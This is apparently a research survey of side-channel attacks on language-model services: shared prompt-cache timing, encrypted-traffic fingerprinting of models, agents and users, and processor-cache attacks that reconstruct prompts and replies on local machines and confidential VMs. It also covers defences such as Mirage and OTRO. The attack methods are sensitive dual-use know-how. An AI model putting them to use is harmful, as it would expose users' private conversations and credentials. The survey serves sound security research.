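| Shared between all customers | Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity, Replicate, and the embedding models of OpenAI and Microsoft Azure |
| Shared only within an organisation | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku |
| No caching detected | Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together, and Azure's GPT-4o mini |

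OpenAI thus shared a cache between all customers for a text-embedding model, but not for the chat model in the test. With the embedding models at OpenAI and Azure, the timing difference became clear only after the victim had sent the same prompt 25 times, possibly because each of several servers had its own cache. An attacker would probably have missed a prompt that somebody sent only once.

The attack works poorly on short prompts. In further tests on three of the services, hits were fairly easy to recognise in prompts above about 1,000 tokens, but the success rate fell towards chance as prompts got shorter. An ordinary question would be safe from this test unless it came after a long text that the attacker also knew.

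Gu and colleagues told the providers about the problem in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out.

A service can use a cache even when no timing difference is detectable. Gu and colleagues couldn't detect caching on DeepSeek from the delay, but its replies included the number of tokens taken from the cache, which confirmed that caching was working. Song and colleagues had found a clear timing difference on DeepSeek, so the difference may have changed with the load or the service's configuration.

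### What counts as a separate customer

According to documentation that Gu and colleagues checked in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches within an organisation, while DeepSeek kept a separate cache for each user. Sharing within an organisation could let an employee test what a colleague had sent. Gu and colleagues suggest that a company can prevent this by creating separate organisations for different groups of staff.

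These boundaries don't protect the users of an application that sends everybody's requests through one account, because the provider sees a single customer, as it did with the document summariser. According to a vulnerability database run by Promptfoo, a maker of tools for testing AI applications, a study called KeyPooling found the same problem in gateways, which pass requests from several customers to an AI provider. The researchers observed reuse between customers in five gateway configurations that they had deliberately set up to pool customers. An application developer therefore has to separate its users even if the provider already separates its own customers.

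### Separate caches and selective sharing

The simplest remedy is to give each customer a separate cache. A server can do this by adding a different secret value, called a salt, to each customer's cache entries, so identical texts from two customers no longer match. Each customer can still reuse the earlier turns of a session.

Researchers disagree about how much separate caches slow replies. Gu and colleagues expect the slowdown to be small because different users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. Yan and Zhang found that separate caches increased the median delay by about 45% for a 14-billion-parameter model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a server with a shared cache could handle about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches.

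Both could be right, because the capacity gained by sharing the cache depends on how much text customers have in common. By Yan and Zhang's formula, the 1.6-fold difference applies when repeating the prefill would add 60% to the server's work. If it would add only 5%, sharing the cache would increase capacity by 5%.

As a compromise, a system called SafeKV sorts cache entries into safe and sensitive ones and shares only the safe ones. According to Promptfoo, it first looks for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers. Any private text the sorting misses remains exposed. In Yan and Zhang's tests, SafeKV reduced one attack's success rate from 6.2% to 2.0%, while separate caches reduced it to 0.5% or less.

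Song and colleagues propose keeping the shared cache but requiring several tokens to match before reusing anything. In a simulation, raising the minimum from one token to four reduced the share of tokens recovered from 91.5% to 49.0% and increased the number of queries needed per token from 215 to 471. This slows the attack but does not stop it, and it does not protect long documents that the attacker already has.

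### Making hits look like misses

Mirage, Yan and Zhang's own defence, keeps the shared cache but delays replies to suspicious requests. It counts how many different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive beginning. By default, the first continuation gets a reply at normal speed, but a second soon afterwards triggers the delay. The count falls gradually over several minutes if the user tries no new continuations.

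Once triggered, Mirage chooses a target time that would be slow even for a miss, based on recent requests of similar length. If the first token is ready at time t₁ and the target is τ, Mirage delays every token in the reply by the same amount:

extra delay = max(0, τ − t₁)

Delaying only the first token would reveal the cache hit. The table shows an invented reply in which the model produces a token every 0.1 seconds and the target is 0.42 seconds.

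| Reply | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit without a defence | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Hit with only the first token delayed | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Hit with every token delayed | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Genuine miss | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The model keeps writing while the server holds back the first token. When the server releases it, two more are ready, and all three arrive together. Delaying the whole stream avoids this burst. It also leaves the GPU free to work on other requests, because only the sending is delayed. If an attacker sends several guesses together, Mirage also puts the replies in random order, which blocks attacks like PromptPeek.

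Yan and Zhang tested Mirage on three models, using 500 invented medical prompts. The next table shows how often each attack recovered its target with no defence and with Mirage. The target was a token in the first and third attacks, and a name with an illness in InputSnatch.

| Attack | 14-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model | 1.8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues' method | 92.4% → 0.2% | 33.4% → 0% | 6.2% → 0% |
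| InputSnatch | 59.4% → 0.4% | 34.2% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% |
| OptiLeak | 68.8% → 0% | 81.8% → 0% | 67.6% → 0% |

The two attacks that measure the delay worked best on the largest model, because that model takes longer to process each token, so a cache hit saves more time. OptiLeak uses the order of the replies, so it also worked well on the smallest model.

Yan and Zhang looked for remaining clues by training classifiers on the timing of the first 16 tokens. They measured the chance that a classifier would rank a randomly chosen hit above a randomly chosen miss, which is 50% for guessing. On the 8-billion-parameter model, that chance fell from 99% without a defence to 56% with Mirage.

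When the classifier used only the gaps between tokens, its score fell from 90% to 53% with Mirage. This is puzzling because Mirage is designed to leave those gaps unchanged, so if they revealed hits before, they should still do so. Conditions on the server may have differed between the two tests, so the result needs independent confirmation.

An ordinary user's first request about a sensitive text took 150 milliseconds with Mirage and 149 without it. During an attack, the same request took 418 milliseconds. Yan and Zhang also tried a version with one count for all users, in which many people asking different questions about the same text look like an attacker. It delayed 93% of legitimate requests, from 25 to 87 milliseconds. Separate counts for each user solved this in a simulation, but someone with many verified accounts could then make one undelayed guess from each.

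An attacker could also wait for the count to fade between guesses. This succeeded 76.5% of the time under idealised conditions, with the victim's text staying in the cache throughout. Yan and Zhang consider the attack unrealistic because other customers' requests would push the text out of the cache during the wait. This is plausible for a cache that lasts five or ten minutes. But Zheng and colleagues list DeepSeek's cache as lasting from hours to days, and if customers shared a cache like that, an attacker would have far more time.

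Mirage hides only the timing. If a service with a shared cache reports how many tokens came from the cache, as DeepSeek's replies do, or charges less for those tokens, an attacker can use the count or the price to check a guess, however long the reply takes. The operator would have to hide those figures too.

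## Session structure: turns, models, agents and tasks

A recording of a whole session contains patterns that a single reply does not. Requests may grow from one turn to the next, users pause to read, and programs that use tools alternate between writing and waiting. An observer can use these patterns to estimate how much conversation came before, recognise the model or guess what kind of work it is doing. Most of these inferences don't require knowing the length of any individual token.

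### Dividing a recording into turns

An observer can divide a simple chat into turns by ignoring packets that carry no data, such as acknowledgements, and pairing each burst from the user with the service's next burst. The table shows an invented session, with reply sizes that exclude the formatting around each token.

| Start (seconds) | End (seconds) | Direction | Size (bytes) | Likely meaning |
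|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0 | from user | 1,200 | first request |
| 0.6 | 7.9 | to user | 1,500 | first reply |
| 49.2 | 49.2 | from user | 3,000 | second request |
| 50.1 | 56.0 | to user | 1,100 | second reply |

The user was probably reading and typing during the 41.3 seconds of silence after the first reply. If the next data after a pause comes from the user, it probably starts a new turn, while data from the service probably continues the same reply.

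Turns are harder to separate in real traffic. A program on the user's computer may run a tool and send back the result, which looks like a new message from the user. Websites also load material in the background. In *PersonaFingerprint*, a study of web browsing, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) consider it unrealistic to expect an observer to find where one page load ends and the next begins. They instead split their recordings into windows of 1,000 packets, regardless of where page loads started or ended.

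Studies of AI traffic have mostly avoided the problem. Pouryousef and colleagues divided their recordings using start and end times logged by their own software, which a real observer wouldn't have. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* that an observer could detect the start of an interaction from a sudden rise in packets or the service's network addresses. They also assume that the user talks to only one AI agent at a time.

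### What the size of a request reveals

A model can take earlier turns into account only if they are in its context. Some programs therefore send the whole conversation again with every new message. If h is the fixed overhead, and uᵢ and rᵢ are the sizes of the user's message and the reply in turn i, the size of request n is:

requestₙ = h + (u₁ + r₁) + … + (uₙ₋₁ + rₙ₋₁) + uₙ

Subtracting the previous request cancels out the overhead and all the older turns:

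uₙ = requestₙ − requestₙ₋₁ − rₙ₋₁

In the invented session, the first request has 800 bytes of overhead and a 400-byte message. The second request is 3,000 bytes. Subtracting the first request (1,200 bytes) and the first reply (1,500 bytes) leaves 300 bytes for the new message. An observer who missed the first turn could tell that the second request contained far more than a short question, but not whether the rest was earlier conversation or a pasted document.

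This conclusion is derived from how such programs build their requests. No published study appears to have tested it on real traffic.

The estimate would be sensitive to small errors. If each message in the history came with a 40-byte label, the second request would contain two more labels than the first. An observer who overlooked them would estimate the new message at 380 bytes instead of 300. Errors in measuring the reply matter even more, since a mistake of one byte per token in a 300-token reply would be as large as the message itself. The observer could reduce both errors by studying the same program with their own account.

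The calculation could also work in reverse. If a service padded its replies but the user's program sent the text back without padding, the growth of the next request would reveal the combined length of the reply and the new message. When the new message was short, this total would be close to the reply's length. Padding only the traffic from the service might therefore not hide the reply's length.

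The method fails when the service keeps the history on its own servers. The user's program then needs to send only the new message and a reference to the conversation, so the request reveals the message's length but nothing about earlier turns. The delay before the first token may still roughly indicate the context's length. Later requests can also omit attached documents if the program uploads them once and then refers to them by an identifier.

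Compression is another obstacle, because the size of compressed text depends on how repetitive the text is as well as its length. A program may also drop old turns or replace them with a summary when the conversation gets too long. The next request could then be smaller than the last, and an observer might mistake it for the start of a new conversation.

### Evidence from longer conversations

Nobody appears to have reconstructed the text of a complete multi-turn conversation from encrypted traffic. Weiss and colleagues, the NetEcho team, and McDonald and Bar Or worked mainly with single turns. Carlini and Nasr used several turns, but only to tell medical conversations from coding ones.

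An observer could plausibly reconstruct a conversation turn by turn, using each guess as context for the next, as Weiss and colleagues do with the parts of a reply. The observer could also estimate the length of each user message from how much the requests grow. But a wrong guess early in the conversation could lead to more wrong guesses later, and researchers haven't measured whether the extra context would help more than the accumulated errors would hurt.

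### Recognising a model by its rhythm

Larger models usually take longer to produce each token. The time between tokens also depends on the model's design, the software that runs it and the hardware. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested whether these differences can identify a model. They suggested that timing might provide evidence for customers who pay a reseller for access to an advanced model and can't easily check which model is really answering.

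The basic measurement is the time between consecutive tokens:

Δtᵢ = tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ

The researchers ran 16 small models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on the same GPU. They recorded the replies on that machine, over a local network, and over the internet between Qatar and Sweden. The table shows the average gap in milliseconds for four of the models, followed by the standard deviation. The first column gives gaps between tokens, and the other two give gaps between packets.

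| Model | Same machine | Local network | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 2.9 ± 0.4 | 3.2 ± 5.7 | 57 ± 101 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 4.8 ± 0.5 | 5.1 ± 6.0 | 92 ± 141 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 7.0 ± 0.6 | 7.3 ± 6.0 | 124 ± 184 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 9.9 ± 0.7 | 10.3 ± 6.9 | 176 ± 306 |

On the same machine, the gaps are so regular that a few tokens would be enough to tell most of these models apart, but a single gap measured over the internet is almost useless for this. Across all 16 models, the average gap over the internet was 13 to 21 times the gap on the original machine. Alhazbi and colleagues attribute the change to network conditions, but random delays lengthen some gaps and shorten others, so they should hardly affect the average over a long reply. A more likely explanation is that the connection combined many tokens into each packet, and packets of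 about 13 to 21 tokens would fit the measured increase.

A classifier trained directly on the internet recordings overfitted to their noise and did badly on new data. The researchers then calculated 36 statistics for each half-second of traffic, such as the average gap, the highest packet rate and how irregular the timing was. They fed a neural network the statistics from 128 overlapping half-seconds at a time, which covered about 13 seconds of traffic. This method identified most of the small models over the internet, but it often confused closely related versions of Microsoft's Phi.

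The team also tested ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral through their websites, training on about 50 minutes of traffic from each. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average score was 85% on traffic from another day. It fell to 74% when the researchers trained the classifier in Qatar and tested it in Sweden, and to 71% when they used a VPN, a service that reroutes traffic through another computer.

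The 36 statistics behind these scores use packet sizes as well as rhythm, despite the paper's title. In many of its mistakes, the classifier confused models from the same company. An on-path observer can often identify the company from its network addresses, and so would need the classifier mainly to tell that company's models apart, which is where it was weakest. The reseller's customer doesn't have those addresses, but the researchers didn't test traffic that had passed through a reseller, which might regroup the tokens.

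The fingerprint also needs updating. Running the small models on a CPU instead of a GPU made them roughly ten times slower, and the researchers acknowledge that a change of hardware would require new training data. Testing on another day doesn't show how long a fingerprint lasts, and in Carlini and Nasr's experiments, one timing classifier stopped working after about a month.

### Why agents have recognisable patterns

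An AI agent is a program in which a model plans several steps and uses tools, such as a search engine, to carry them out. Each tool takes a characteristic amount of time and returns a different kind of result. The traffic between the user and the agent therefore has larger-scale patterns than the steady stream of an ordinary reply.

Zhang and colleagues recorded several examples on ChatGPT:

- A web search produced one burst during the search and another while the model summarised the results.
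- A diagram tool began with a text description, followed by a long silence while an outside service drew the diagram. The browser then made several more requests after the reply had ended.
- An image generator wrote a description, paused, and finished with a large transfer as the browser downloaded the picture.
- A reply without tools produced a fairly even flow.

These patterns don't depend on token lengths, so grouping and padding tokens would not remove them. The AgentPrint attack divides each recording into 1,800 equal slices of time. For each slice, it counts the packets and bytes travelling in each direction, which gives 7,200 numbers in total. A neural network then looks for patterns in these numbers.

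The team tested AgentPrint on GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can create and share. They chose 50 popular ones and wrote 150 prompts for each. When every recording came from one of these 50, the classifier had an average F1 score of 0.866 and an accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 2% for random guessing. For these results, the classifier also used connections to other websites, such as pages that the user opened from links in the reply. Its F1 score was 0.824 when it used only the traffic to ChatGPT.

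A harder test included recordings from GPTs outside the list, which the classifier had to label as unknown. The F1 score fell only slightly, to 0.848 with all the traffic and 0.812 with ChatGPT traffic alone. But the unknown recordings came from 166 GPTs, while users had created about 755,000 by October 2024. A real observer would encounter many more unfamiliar agents, some of which could resemble those on the list.

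AgentPrint could also distinguish among five agent activities, such as generating an image or calling an outside service. The main text gives an F1 score of 0.924 for this test, but the appendix gives 0.889, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The choice of agents and prompts made the attack easier. The researchers left out GPTs that worked like the ordinary chatbot, wrote prompts to trigger each agent's special functions, and discarded text-only replies under 500 characters. Someone who asks a medical GPT for a recipe would probably get an ordinary text reply with no distinctive pattern. But the researchers also gave similar agents the same prompts, which made those agents harder to tell apart.

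AgentPrint also assumes the observer knows which traffic is going to an AI service. Without that knowledge, even detecting an agent can be difficult. *Detecting Shadow AI* argues that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that doesn't use AI. In its tests on a company-style computer, two simple rules based on programs' connections and commands wrongly flagged every twin as an agent. The rules didn't use packet size or timing, so the result doesn't directly test traffic fingerprinting, but it shows why it matters to know which service a program is using.

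### Profiling users over time

A list of the agents a person uses can reveal more than any one conversation. A software developer is likely to use coding agents, and a medical researcher is likely to use agents that search the scientific literature. Zhang and colleagues used such lists to infer people's occupations.

They began with O\*NET, a database that breaks 923 occupations down into work activities. They grouped the occupations into 12 broad categories by the activities they share, then matched each agent to the activities it could help with. This gave every agent a score for each category. To profile a user, they ranked the user's agents from most to least used and added up the scores, giving less weight to agents further down the list:

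score for category c = Σ α(1 − α)ⁱ⁻¹ × Rᵢ,c

Here Rᵢ,c is the score of the i-th agent for category c, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The method doesn't need examples of real people whose occupations are known.

The top three guesses included the correct category for 73.9% of 3,306 simulated users in occupations where AI tools are especially useful. The figure was 58.9% for simulated users from all 923 occupations and 69.1% for 49 real people who had used AI agents before. Picking three of the 12 categories at random would succeed 25% of the time.

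The real participants reported which agents they preferred, and the researchers simulated recognition errors by randomly swapping positions in the rankings. The experiment therefore shows that a fairly accurate list of agents can reveal a person's broad occupation. The researchers didn't follow anyone's traffic over time, so whether an observer could compile such a list from weeks of real traffic is still untested.

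*PersonaFingerprint* tries to infer more directly what type of person someone is from how they browse. Song and colleagues had AI agents visit ten websites while acting as 15 characters, including a "Price-Sensitive Online Shopper" and a "Skeptical Fact-Checker". Using only the sizes, directions and timing of 1,000 packets, a classifier identified the character about 84% of the time. It was trained on 5,000 windows of traffic per character, and with only 500 its accuracy was 55%.

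When tested on characters they hadn't seen before, classifiers trained separately for each website wrongly matched 34.4% of the windows to one of the 15 known characters. An observer could easily form a confident but false description of a user. The traffic also came from ordinary websites, not AI chats, and the characters were written instructions to a language model. Real people may behave less consistently than these characters.

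*Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs* tested nine established methods for recognising websites, using 20 sites and traffic from 30 people. All nine were less than 10% accurate when trained only on scripted browsing. AgentPrint's recordings also came from an automated browser, so its accuracy could fall when people use the same agents in their own ways.

### A benchmark for models, prompts and tasks

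Pouryousef and colleagues designed their benchmark to test several kinds of fingerprinting on data collected in the same way. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, each time in a new session, which produced 60,000 interactions. The prompts covered six categories: summarising, coding, mathematics, logic, technical explanations and harmful requests. The benchmark also has a separate set of recordings of teams of agents working on shared tasks.

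The paper reports higher accuracy in its abstract and introduction than in its detailed results. It does not describe the tests that produced the higher figures, so the detailed results are safer to use. The table shows both sets of figures, along with the conditions for the detailed results.

| What the observer infers | Chance | Detailed result | Conditions | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, out of 10 | 10% | 95.7% | New prompts, one recording per model and prompt | 97.7% |
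| Prompt category, out of 6 | 16.7% | 67.4% | New prompts, known model, reply traffic only | 76.7% |
| Team's task, out of 10 | 10% | 85.3% or 86.0% | New tasks, all agents visible, depending on how the team is organised | up to 90.7% |

The number of team recordings also differs. The abstract mentions 2,838 successful runs, while the experiment description lists 4,070, of which 3,970 had usable traffic.

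#### Models

Bursts were the most useful signal for recognising the model. Statistics about their size, length and spacing were 94.2% accurate on their own, compared with 95.7% for all 168 measurements. Packet sizes alone gave 87.8%, timing 66.5%, and the total volume and direction of traffic 30.2%. Removing the burst statistics lowered accuracy to 86.3%, while removing any other group made no difference or slightly improved it.

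The researchers also estimated how much information each signal contained. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Burst sizes in the reply traffic supplied 3.02 bits, and the gaps between packets supplied 1.68.

Much of this information seems to have little to do with how the models write. The size of the smallest burst from the server was almost constant for each model, with eight different values across the ten models. If it never varied, an observer could identify the model 80% of the time from this size alone, gaining about 2.9 bits of information. A constant size is unlikely to come from the text of the replies, which changed with every prompt. A short status message containing the model's name, for example, would produce the same pattern.

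The paper acknowledges that such records may contribute, and concludes that the fingerprint belongs to the whole system that serves the model. This would explain why the classifier could easily separate two models built from the same version of Qwen. It also means accuracy might be much lower on a commercial service that formats every model's traffic identically.

The fingerprint became less reliable when conditions changed. Adding instructions before and after each prompt reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature reduced it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. Increasing the number of models from five to 20 reduced accuracy from 98.5% to 92.2%.

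#### Prompt categories

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each model to identify the category of a prompt. They found that request size offered a shortcut, because the typical request to summarise a text took up 1,388 bytes, while the typical mathematics question took up about 78. Using only the requests, the classifier was right 51.7% of the time, so the researchers based their main result on the replies alone.

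Code and mathematics were the hardest categories to separate. The classifier mistook 16% of the coding replies for mathematics and 15% of the mathematics replies for code. Both kinds of reply tend to proceed in steps, and the models produced them with similar timing.

This result is less certain than the large number of recordings suggests. Each category had only ten prompts, and 100 recordings of the same prompt are weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a different one. If the recordings of a prompt tended to be classified correctly or incorrectly together, the test would be closer to 60 independent trials than to 60,000. The margin of error for the 67.4% would then be about 12 percentage points.

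Every test prompt also belonged to one of the six categories the classifier could choose from, so it was not tested on other kinds of prompt, such as requests for travel advice or conversations about a relationship. All the models in the test were also used in training. They had roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters and ran on the researchers' own server, although the paper's title refers to cloud services.

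#### Teams of agents

In the last part of the benchmark, teams of two to five agents worked on ten kinds of task, including bargaining, fixing software, analysing contracts and answering medical questions. All the agents used the same small Llama model. The observer could see the encrypted traffic between each agent and the model, but not the messages the agents sent one another.

The researchers organised the teams either as a graph, in which every agent could communicate with every other, or as a star, in which all communication went through a central planner. The next table shows how often the classifier identified the kind of task, giving each of the ten kinds equal weight in the average.

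| Information available | Graph | Star |
|---|---|---|
| All measurements, all agents | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| No packet sizes or data volumes, all agents | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| All measurements, one agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| All measurements, up to four agents | 84.3% | 85.9% |

Observing one agent's traffic, rather than the whole team's, was often enough, probably because that agent's requests reflected the shared task. However, some teams had only two members, so one agent could account for half of the traffic.

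In both arrangements, the most useful measurement was the size of the larger bursts sent to the model. This is consistent with requests growing when they contain documents, instructions and earlier messages. However, four kinds of task came with the software that ran the teams, and the other six came from separate sources. Software problems, medical questions and debate topics naturally differ in length and format, so the classifier may partly have recognised a task's source rather than what the agents were doing. The researchers had avoided this problem in the test of prompt categories.

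The results obtained without sizes or volumes are better evidence that the work itself leaves a pattern. They were still more than five times as accurate as guessing. However, the timing could also reflect request length, since longer requests take more time to process.

The researchers recorded the team traffic inside their own computer, so it had none of the delays or losses of a real network. Even so, the classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when it was trained on one team arrangement and tested on the other. An observer who didn't know how a company had organised its agents would need examples of many possible arrangements, or would make many more errors.

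## When the observer runs on the same machine

When someone runs a language model on their own computer, its replies don't travel over the internet, so an on-path observer has nothing to record. But other programs on that computer share its processor with the model. A program that can't read the model's text can still find out which parts of memory the model has just used, and those parts depend on the tokens.

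### How cache timing works

A processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches, small memories that it can read much faster than main memory. These caches are hardware, unlike the prefix caches that some services share between customers. In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) found that a read took about 100 processor cycles if the data was in the cache and 370 if it wasn't.

A spy program can exploit this in two ways. In Flush+Reload, the spy and the victim share some memory, such as a file that both have open. The spy removes an item from the cache, waits, and times how long it takes to read the item. If the read is fast, the victim has used the item in the meantime. Prime+Probe needs no shared memory. The spy fills part of the cache with its own data, waits, and reads the data back. If the read is slow, the victim's data has pushed out some of the spy's data. This shows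 which part of the cache the victim used, but not which item, because many items compete for each part.

Cache timing can reveal text because models handle tokens as numbers and use tables to convert them, and every token has its own place in each table. The tokenizer looks up the number for each piece of the prompt, the model looks up each token's embedding, and a detokenizer looks up the text for each number the model generates.

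### From timings to sentences

The attack in *Detokenization Leaks* targets the last of these tables. To detect when a lookup is about to happen, the spy first uses Flush+Reload on the detokenizer's code, which operating systems normally share between programs that use the same library. This method detected 97.66% of 1.2 million simulated conversions, with no false alarms.

The table itself isn't shared, so the spy then switches to Prime+Probe. It times all 64 sections, called sets, of the small cache closest to the processor core. If each table entry takes up E bytes, the token with number r uses this set:

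set = ⌊(r × E mod 4096) / 64⌋

A memory page is 4,096 bytes, and the cache stores data in 64-byte units. If each token's entry took 32 bytes (an invented size), tokens 1,000, 1,001 and 1,128 would all use set 52. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 500 tokens share each set. The timings are also noisy, and a classifier that tried to identify the token from them was right less than 1% of the time.

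The team therefore tried to identify each token's group instead of the exact token. They trained a small neural network to recognise repeated timings of the same token as similar, then sorted the tokens into 64 groups and gave each group a symbol. The method put about 75% of timings in the right group. Two language models then translate a reply's sequence of symbols into English, as Weiss and colleagues' models do with token lengths.

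To learn which timings belong to which tokens, the attacker has to send prompts to the victim's running model. Local model servers such as Ollama accept prompts from any program on the computer by default. About 250 requests asking the model to repeat chosen words were enough, and took six minutes. With ordinary questions, which would look less suspicious, the attacker needed about 7,650 requests and three hours. Restarting the model changes the timings, so the attacker has to learn them again.

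### Accuracy in the laboratory and on OpenClaw

The team tested the attack on a laptop and a desktop with Intel processors, using two common detokenizer libraries. The table shows how often an AI judge accepted the reconstructed text. The ranges cover both computers and both libraries.

| Dataset | Model | First 32 tokens | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (general questions) | Phi-3-mini | 55–62% | 84–87% |
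| UltraChat | Llama 3 | 26–45% | 57–75% |
| ChatDoctor (medical advice) | Phi-3-mini | 64–85% | 90–93% |
| ChatDoctor | Llama 3 | 34–52% | 60–81% |
| Code-Alpaca (programming) | Phi-3-mini | 85–90% | 88–96% |
| Code-Alpaca | Llama 3 | 50–82% | 49–87% |

Llama 3 was harder to attack, probably because its vocabulary is four times as large, so more tokens share each set.

The judge was lenient. For UltraChat, it was told to accept a guess that captured the original's topic, intent, structure, style or key points, even partially. For code, the paper describes a test of whether two programs do the same thing, but the judge was told to compare only things like the general topic and structure. It accepted a program that computed a hash in place of one that encrypted a message. It also accepted a medical reply in which a probable yeast infection had become "traumatic injury or Oral Thrush or hemorrhage".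 Exact recovery was much rarer. In the best set-up for UltraChat, 18% of openings and 0.5% of whole replies were identical to the original.

In these tests, the team also timed each token separately, 50 times, and matched the timings to text from the datasets instead of recording whole replies as a model wrote them. For a more realistic test, they attacked OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can manage a user's files and carry out other tasks. They sent it 25,000 UltraChat prompts and recorded the timings live. The judge accepted 30% of the openings, compared with 62% in the equivalent laboratory test.

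The team attributes the drop to irregular timing and imperfect alignment. Less training data may also have contributed, since the laboratory models had about 287,000 replies to learn from. The OpenClaw prompts were general questions, so the test doesn't show whether the attack could recover an email or password that the agent was handling.

A newer processor also made the attack less accurate. On a 13th-generation Intel laptop chip, the judge accepted 38% of openings from Phi-3-mini and 32% from Llama 3.

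### Earlier attacks on the embedding table

Two attacks from 2025 target the embedding table, which is part of the model file. If the spy opens the same file as the victim, the operating system can keep one copy in memory for both. The spy can then use Flush+Reload on the table, and a hit identifies an exact token rather than a group of tokens.

Adiletta and Sunar's spy program checks a list of chosen tokens in turn. If the list is too long, a token's data may leave the cache before the program returns to it, but a list that is too short misses most of the text. A list of about 200 tokens worked best. From a single English reply, the attack recovered up to 40% of the tokens. But the list came from the most common words in film scripts, such as "the" and "and", so the recovered tokens would reveal much less than 40% of the meaning.

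Randomly generated access keys were easier to recover because the tested kind contains only digits, hyphens and the letters a to f, which limits the possible tokens. The spy recovered an average of 80% to 90% of a key from one exchange. It needed 18 exchanges to recover the whole key when it watched 200 tokens, and nine when it watched 400.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, monitored embedding-table lookups for every token in the vocabulary. The model looks up a reply's tokens one at a time at regular intervals, which reveals their order and helps expose false hits. It looks up the prompt's tokens almost together during prefill, so their order is lost. The researchers trained one language model to clean up the recovered reply and another to put the prompt's tokens in order, using the reply as a guide.

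On average, the recovered replies differed from the originals by 5.2% in edit distance, and the prompts by 17.3%. Long prompts were much harder to put in the right order. With Google's Gemma 2, edit similarity was 87% for a set of prompts averaging 20 tokens, but 34% for a set averaging 183. All the long prompts still counted as successes because the researchers judged success by cosine similarity.

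The two research groups disagree about how often this leak occurs. Gao and colleagues say popular local programs look up embeddings on the CPU by default, even when a GPU does the rest of the work. According to *Detokenization Leaks*, the embedding table stays on the GPU when the whole model fits there, which removes the leak. Gao and colleagues detected the signal on a computer with a GPU, so their view holds for at least some set-ups.

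The newer attack doesn't depend on where the embedding table is, but its spy must share a physical core with the victim through hyper-threading, which lets two programs use one core at once. The spy must also be able to send prompts to the model, a condition missing from the paper's table of assumptions. Gao and colleagues' spy sends no prompts. Turning off hyper-threading would block the newer attack but could reduce the computer's performance by 25% to 35%.

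### Why encrypted memory still leaks

Some cloud companies offer confidential virtual machines, in which the processor encrypts a customer's memory so even the company can't read it. Encryption hides the data at each address, but not which addresses a program uses, much as TLS hides a message's text but not its size. The tokenizer's tables stay at the same addresses until the program restarts. An attacker who works out which address belongs to which token can therefore reconstruct a prompt without decrypting anything.

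*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues) demonstrated this on TDX, Intel's version of the technology. The attacker controls the host, the computer that runs the virtual machine. The host still manages the virtual machine's memory, so it can block access to a page and get an alert when the program tries to use it. It then checks the cache to see which part of the page the program needed.

After about six hours of sending its own prompts to locate the tokens, the attacker could read other people's prompts. It recovered 287 of 500 one-sentence questions exactly with Llama 3.2 and 316 with Gemma 3. In a test with invented personal profiles, it recovered complete credit card details 79% and 94% of the time. Vendors usually exclude this kind of attack from the protections they promise for confidential machines.

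The model's calculations can also leak tokens. Some serving systems save time by skipping neurons, small units of the model, that are inactive for the current token. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked one such system, PowerInfer, inside a TDX machine. The host records which of 100 chosen neurons PowerInfer uses. It then tests tokens on its own copy of the model, starting with the most likely, and picks the first one that activates the same neurons.

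The recovered prompts and replies scored above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences and gives identical texts a score of 1. Monitoring slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%. The attacker needs control of the host and a copy of the model's weights, but doesn't have to send any prompts. The attack still worked with 400 neurons when the customer had privately adapted the model. The attack doesn't apply to systems that use every neuron for every token.

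### Hiding the lookups

Oblivious RAM stores data so that the addresses a program reads reveal nothing about which entries it is looking up. The version Hornetz and colleagues tried made each tokenizer lookup 53 to 369 times slower. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with much less overhead.

They started with an older design that stores the table in a secret random order. The program keeps the entries it has read in a small private store. When it needs one of them again, it uses the stored copy and reads a dummy entry from the table, so an observer sees a new address either way. After a fixed number of reads, the program has to reshuffle the whole table, which is slow.

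OTRO avoids most of the waiting by keeping 26 to 40 shuffled copies of the tokenizer's tables. The tables' contents never change, so one copy can serve requests while OTRO reshuffles others. OTRO also splits long prompts into chunks, so the GPU can begin prefill on one chunk while the main processor tokenizes the next.

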